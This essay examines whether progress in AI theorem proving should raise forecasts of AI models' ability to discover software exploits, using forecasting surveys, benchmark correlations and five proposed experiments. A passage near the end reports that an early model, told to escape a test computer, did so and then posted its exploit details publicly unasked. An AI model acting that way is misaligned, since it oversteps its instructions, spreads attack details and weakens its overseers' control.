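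Pimpale and colleagues used mathematics only to test their method on past data. The two fields can be compared directly using *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a survey in which Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 to predict the best AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results. The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, which was 20 points too low. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

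Both figures need some correction. The survey told people that the best Cybench score was 35%, but OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45%. If respondents had predicted the same 27-point rise from the right starting point, they would have said 72%, so the survey's mistake accounts for about half of their error. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

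Forecasts for 2026 have been both too low and too high. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave a 13% chance that any model would reach 80% on the benchmark's hardest tier by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, although corrections to the problems had helped. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community expected the top score on Epoch AI's general capability index to reach 164 by the end of April, but it reached 159, a shortfall of about four months' progress at the recent pace.

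| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| General capability index, April 2026 (Metaculus) | 164 | 159 |

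Forecast errors in mathematics and hacking did not reliably go in the same direction. The Metaculus forecast was too high in the same month that Mythos Preview pulled ahead of the trend in exploits, though that model has no published value on the general index. Individual forecasters' optimism about AI was also more accurate in one field than in others. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project staff did especially well on Cybench, but their worst errors came from expecting too much progress in software repair or machine-learning research.

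A forecast of exploit scores based on general progress therefore needs a wide range. Only 70% of the ranges that survey respondents gave for Cybench contained the result, though respondents thought each range had an 80% chance of doing so.

### The case for raising a cyber forecast

Anyone who raises a forecast of exploit discovery because of a new proof assumes several things, including that the prover is a general model that could also work on software, as is now often the case.

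Another premise is that proving theorems and developing exploits involve similar work. In the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a former vulnerability researcher describes about 80% of the field's work as giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles. Researchers look for known kinds of bug, then work out which conditions an input must meet to reach and exploit them. A model that can keep track of thousands of lines of proof should be good at the second part. One of the author's colleagues expects people who use formal methods and program analysis to dominate the field, in which case better proving would matter directly. The author disagrees, partly because Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found serious flaws by having a general model examine each file of a project in turn, without special tools.

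The argument also depends on the developer not having published anything more relevant. Mathematical news is most valuable when that is true, as o3 illustrates. Its FrontierMath score was public in December 2024. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues noted that nobody had yet published a Cybench score for it, though by then OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 58% on the company's own professional hacking challenges, up from 23% for o1. Someone who raised their hacking forecast in December because of the mathematics would have been right, months before the hacking scores came out. But OpenAI had also announced a large gain in software repair, which would have justified the same change.

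Cyber forecasts have been too low in the past, which is a good reason to raise them whether or not machine theorem proving has advanced. This kind of underestimate isn't limited to hacking. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert predicted a best score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

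### The case against

The main objection is that forecasters usually have better evidence than proof benchmarks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method that matches each step of an attack with the most relevant benchmark, such as a coding test for writing malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tells estimators that capabilities are generally correlated, but that uncertainty grows as the capability being estimated becomes less like what the benchmark measures. By that standard, a proof benchmark is a much less direct indicator of exploit skill than AISI's hacking tasks or a test of software repair.

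Skill at mathematical proofs carries over poorly even to proofs about software. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) tested four provers trained on large collections of formal proofs, using 427 tasks that required proving programs correct in Lean. The best proved 23.8%, while a much smaller model trained on proofs about code proved 62.0%. The comparison is unequal because the smaller model used a more elaborate search with a larger budget. Mathematical training did seem to help somewhat, since the best of the four provers did slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex, a strong general model that had to write each proof in one pass. Still, if mathematical training helps this little with proving programs correct, it is unlikely to help much with finding exploits.

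Developing exploits also requires knowledge that can't be learned from proofs. According to the essay on vulnerability research, exploit developers once had to learn how font libraries arrange their memory, only because font code was a convenient place to take control of a program. The essay attributes most successful exploits to determination, luck, ordinary programming and debugging skill, and familiarity with earlier work.

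Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether training on mathematics helps or hurts ordinary programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics often made models worse at coding. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to choose the best of several solutions, and found that practice on mathematics improved their choices in coding, while practice on coding did little for their choices in mathematics.

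The correlations discussed earlier give a rough idea of how much it matters that evidence be closely related to exploit discovery. Suppose a new model is six months ahead of the trend in mathematics, and that models stray from the trend by similar amounts in both fields. If the correlation between different kinds of benchmark is 0.68, a forecaster who knows nothing else should expect the model to be about 0.68 × 6 = 4 months ahead in exploits. Part of that correlation comes from newer models being better at everything, so four months may be too much.

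If the forecaster already knows the model's general capability, a further six months of progress in mathematics should move the exploit forecast much less. With an illustrative correlation of 0.80 between general capability and each field, the forecast moves forward by about three weeks, but with 0.85 it moves back by about four. The sensible change is therefore close to zero.

### What kind of proving news is it?

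Forecasts should move most when a theorem-proving result comes from a new general model with no published security scores. They should move further if the model did well on many fresh problems than if it proved one famous theorem, because a developer may announce a single success without reporting the many failures before it.

A gain by a specialised prover should barely change forecasts of what current models can do to software. It may reveal a training method that security companies could copy, but the forecast should rise only when they start copying it. Provers trained on software are a partial exception. *Goedel-Code-Prover* searches automatically for a counterexample before trying to prove a program correct, and it found one for 47 of the 427 tasks. These came from automated testing rather than from proofs, but a system that combines the two could help people find bugs in code that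 has a written specification.

News of a better harness shows that an existing model can do more than people had thought. In the *Goedel-Code-Prover* experiments, the search method alone raised an ordinary open model's success rate from 20.1% to 44.9% on one set of programs. Moalla and colleagues found that their simple proving agent, h1, did far better than the simple agent that Goedel-Architect's developers had used as a baseline, with the same language model. How much this matters for exploit discovery depends on whether the improvement would work outside Lean. A search engine for Lean theorems wouldn't help anyone attack a browser, but summarising failed attempts so that the next one starts better, which greatly improved h1's results, might help with any long task. An improvement that carries over to security work would justify modestly raising estimates of what existing models could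 do with good security tools, but not changing the expected date of the next model.

If the gain came from a larger budget, the forecast of the model's underlying ability should not change. The result shows what the gain costs, which matters for security if attackers could afford to spend as much. AISI's tests already show that models succeed more often at hacking tasks when they use more tokens, so another example from mathematics adds little.

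Announcements often mix these sources of progress. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) notes that Aleph Prover solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems by combining GPT-5.2 with a system that plans and checks subproblems. AxiomProver solved all twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam exam, but its developer published the proofs without a full description of the system. Running the previous model in the new harness, at the same cost, would show how much of the gain came from the model. Until someone runs that test, a forecaster should adjust less than for a clear gain by a general model.

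### Five tests

Five tests could help to decide between transfer and a shared cause.

| Test | Result expected if transfer is real | Result expected from a shared cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised prover against its base model | The prover does better on security tasks | No gain, or a loss |
| Equal extra training on proofs or coding | Both versions get better at exploits | Only the version trained on coding clearly improves |
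| Models released within six months | Those unusually good at proofs for their general level are also unusually good at exploits | No such pattern |
| Results by stage of exploitation | Proof training helps most with long chains of dependent steps | Proof training helps at no stage |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Proof scores improve predictions based on general capability | They add nothing |

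The cheapest experiment is to compare a prover with its base model on exploit discovery, because someone else has already paid for the training. Specialising can damage tool use, so the researchers should supply a harness that runs the tools for both models. They should also test a model specialised in an unrelated subject, to see how much damage specialising does by itself.

Small provers would fail at nearly every full exploit, so the test needs many easier tasks, such as triggering a known flaw. If the base model succeeds on 10% of tasks and the prover on 15%, the test needs about 680 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating the two sets of results as independent. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, it needs about 1,770 tasks per model, more than the 1,507 in CyberGym, the benchmark of crashes.

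**Equal extra training.** Researchers would train copies of one general model on either proofs or code, leave another copy unchanged, and test all of them on both proofs and exploits. This is the best of the five tests because the researchers control what differs between the models. They could follow the design in *GlyphBench* (2026), which describes training one copy of a model on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 coding problems, with the same settings. The mathematics score rose quickly and levelled off, while the coding score rose more slowly and erratically. Since the same amount of training can produce different amounts of learning, the researchers would need to compare the copies at several points during training.

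A modest amount of training can be useful. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks raised the scores of the model Kimi K2.7 Code on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The proof version would need a comparable set of tasks in which the model works with Lean over many steps. Each version would also need several training runs, because a small gain from a single run, such as the 1 to 3 points that reinforcement learning added in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, could be chance.

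One test is to compare recent models of the same age, which is easy because Epoch AI publishes the benchmark results behind its cyber index. Limiting the sample to models released within six months of each other removes most of the effect of general progress over time, but leaves very few models. *System Card* (be7a) lists 2026 US mathematical olympiad scores of 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.3% for Opus 4.6. In ExploitGym, these models exploited 54, 12 and 15 flaws respectively. Mythos Preview scored only 2.4 points more than GPT-5.4 on the olympiad but exploited almost three times as many flaws.

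Even with more models, a positive correlation would be ambiguous, because some companies may have invested in both mathematics and security. A clear lack of correlation would be more informative.

**Results by stage.** Researchers could combine this test with the equal-training experiment by scoring each copy on finding a flaw, triggering it, controlling memory and running code. If proofs teach a model to sustain long reasoning, the copy trained on proofs should gain most in the later stages. Comparing ordinary scores on different benchmarks would not show this, because the stages also differ in difficulty. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 93% on CVE-Bench, 83.6% on CyberGym and about 70% of the capabilities in ExploitBench, but 25% on ExploitGym in two hours, or 35% in six. Such a model has the most room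 to improve on the hardest tests, whatever its training.

Finding flaws is the hardest stage to measure. Epoch AI suggests that a private Anthropic benchmark may come closest to measuring it, but that benchmark also tests exploitation. Many attempts may also depend on very few flaws. In Anthropic's Firefox test, models made 250 attempts, starting from 50 kinds of crash, but nearly every success used the same two bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed these bugs, apparently because it had focused on them as promising but couldn't exploit them. The researchers should therefore count distinct flaws rather than successful attempts.

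**Forecasts registered in advance.** Two forecasting methods would predict each new model's exploit scores before anyone ran the tests. One would use release date, general capability and software scores, and the other would add proof scores. If the second made smaller errors over many releases, proof scores would be useful for forecasting. This test cannot identify the cause, because proof scores could be useful for reasons other than transfer, for instance if developers regularly adopted training methods from mathematics. The forecasts would need to name the exact model version, harness and budget, since a later version of Mythos Preview did much better than an earlier one on AISI's networks. The test would mostly require time, because it needs results from many releases.

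The tests carry some risk of misuse, though none requires training a model on exploits. Researchers can limit the risk by using flaws that developers have already fixed and by publishing scores without the working attacks. If proof training produced a better attacker, they would have a reason not to release that model. They would also need to isolate the models securely during testing. Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos Preview, told to escape from a closed test computer, succeeded and then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

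### How much one result should count

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that proof training improves exploit discovery, and that the alternative is a shared cause alone. A well-run version of the equal-training test finds no gain. The forecaster judges that such a null result had a probability of 0.1 if transfer is real and 0.7 if it is not. (The second figure is below 1 because chance or a flaw in the test could produce an apparent gain.) Bayes' rule gives the new probability of transfer:

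(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%

If the test had found a gain, the probability would have risen to 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

A weaker test would change the forecast much less. If the test had too few tasks, or the model could barely use a debugger, a null result might have a probability of 60% even if transfer is real, and 80% if it is not. The probability of transfer would then fall only from 50% to about 43%. Bringing it below 12.5% would take seven independent null results of this kind, and repeated tests of the same small prover would not be independent.

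Suppose that, if transfer is real, training that puts a model six months ahead in proofs also puts it two months ahead in exploits. Before any test, a forecaster who learns that a developer has given a model such training should expect it to be one month further ahead in exploits (0.5 × 2). That estimate rises to a month and a half after a positive result, and falls to nearly four weeks after the weak null result or about a week after the strong one. Even after a null result, news of a new general model's proof scores would justify a larger change if it had no published security scores, because a shared cause is enough to make the news informative without transfer.
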